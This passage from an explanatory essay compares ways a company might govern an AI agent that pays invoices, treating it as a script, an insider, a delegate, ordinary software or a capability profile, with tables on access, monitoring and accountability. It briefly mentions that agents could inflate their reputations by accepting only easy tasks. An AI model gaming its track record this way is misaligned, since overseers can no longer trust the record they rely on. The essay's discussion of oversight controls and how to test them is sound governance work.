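| Property | Script that posts payments | Agent that drafts payments for a clerk | Same agent with a broad finance login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Efficacy (reach) | 2 or 3 | 2 | 3 or 4 |
| Goal complexity | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Generality | 1 | 2 | 2 |

These illustrative ratings show differences that a single category would hide. The last two columns describe the same model, with only its access and the clerk's role changed, but a company with one set of rules for "agents" would treat the two deployments alike. The script may also deserve stronger safeguards than the agent that only drafts, based on reach alone.

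Some of the ratings are uncertain because the scheme has no clear place for direct payments. It divides an agent's surroundings into simulated ones, those where it acts through people, and physical ones. An agent that pays suppliers directly neither acts through people nor moves physical objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call their framework preliminary and suggest that it could also consider speed and whether an action can be reversed, which would both help with rating payments.

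An agent's profile also goes out of date when somebody gives the model another tool or a longer memory. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel leave open how much change should trigger a new rating. Until the company sets that threshold, an agent could gain the ability to email suppliers while keeping the controls that suited it before.

A manager who thinks of an agent as a script will still underrate its autonomy. The agent's reach is harder to misjudge, because an administrator can list what its login allows without knowing how the agent works. A company could therefore assess reach first and run trials before rating autonomy.

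### The chair invoice under each approach

| How the company treats the agent | Access | Monitoring | Who answers if it pays for all 100 chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | One lasting finance login | Error log and exceptions list | The coder or operator |
| Insider | Its own identity, with limits that the ledger enforces | Tamper-proof log outside the agent, and a person who can stop it | The company, which also tells those affected |
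| Delegate | Lasting permission to read, and permission to pay one invoice at a time | Each result checked, with written conditions for stopping to ask | Whoever delegated the task, even without fault |
| Ordinary software | The access its tested function needs | Error rates from repeated trials and random checks | The company that configured, tested and deployed it |
| Profile | Tighter as reach increases | Closer as autonomy and goal complexity increase | Needs a separate rule |

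The alternatives to treating an agent as a script support largely the same limits on access. Any of them would give a company reason to deny the agent permission to amend orders, or to require approval for each amendment. If the company's main goal is to limit access, which alternative it chooses matters less than whether it stops treating the agent as a script.

They disagree more about how a good record should affect oversight. Suppose the agent works for six months without a known error. Tomašev and colleagues would let it build a reputation. A trusted agent would work with little intervention, while an unproven one would face payment limits and mandatory oversight. If an agent's reputation score fell suddenly, the system would automatically cancel its permissions. Nadella would still assume that the model might be compromised. A company that treated the agent as software could relax its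 checks if trials supported it, but would repeat the trials after the next model update.

A human employee's good record is partly evidence of character, but *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* argues that an agent's consistency shows only that its working conditions have been stable. Even after six good months, a new type of invoice or an outage could make the agent behave in ways that its record didn't predict. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that agents could improve their reputations by accepting only easy tasks. An invoice agent's record could be misleading even if the agent doesn't choose its tasks, since most invoices are easy.

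Reputation may therefore be useful as information even if, as Kolt argues, it doesn't influence the agent. The organization would need to build the agent's record from random checks that include difficult invoices, and restart it whenever the model or its tools change.

### Arguments still waiting for a test

Nobody appears to have tested any of these approaches as a whole on people who oversee real agents. The closest evidence comes from the tool label in the Wiles experiment, which supports treating agents as ordinary software. But the label came without a warning that the tool might behave unpredictably, and that warning is an essential part of the approach. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, shares the concern about humanlike language but acknowledges that establishing the effects of such language still requires controlled, long-term research.

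The insider and delegate approaches rest on argument and on experience with people and older software. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel apply their profiles to four systems, but do not report whether independent raters would agree or whether the matching controls prevent harm. Some individual controls have better evidence. For instance, unsafe runs fell sharply when Hossain and colleagues let software block actions directly, which supports placing limits outside the model, however a company views the agent.

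A company could run its own small test by asking several managers to rate the same agent's autonomy and reach independently. If their ratings differed widely, controls based on a profile would depend on who filled in the form. The company could also run a version of the Wiles experiment that compares the labels "insider", "delegate" and "software". If managers who had read that the agent might amend an order chose the same controls under all three labels, the company could worry less about the label and make sure that everyone who approves an agent knows it might amend orders.
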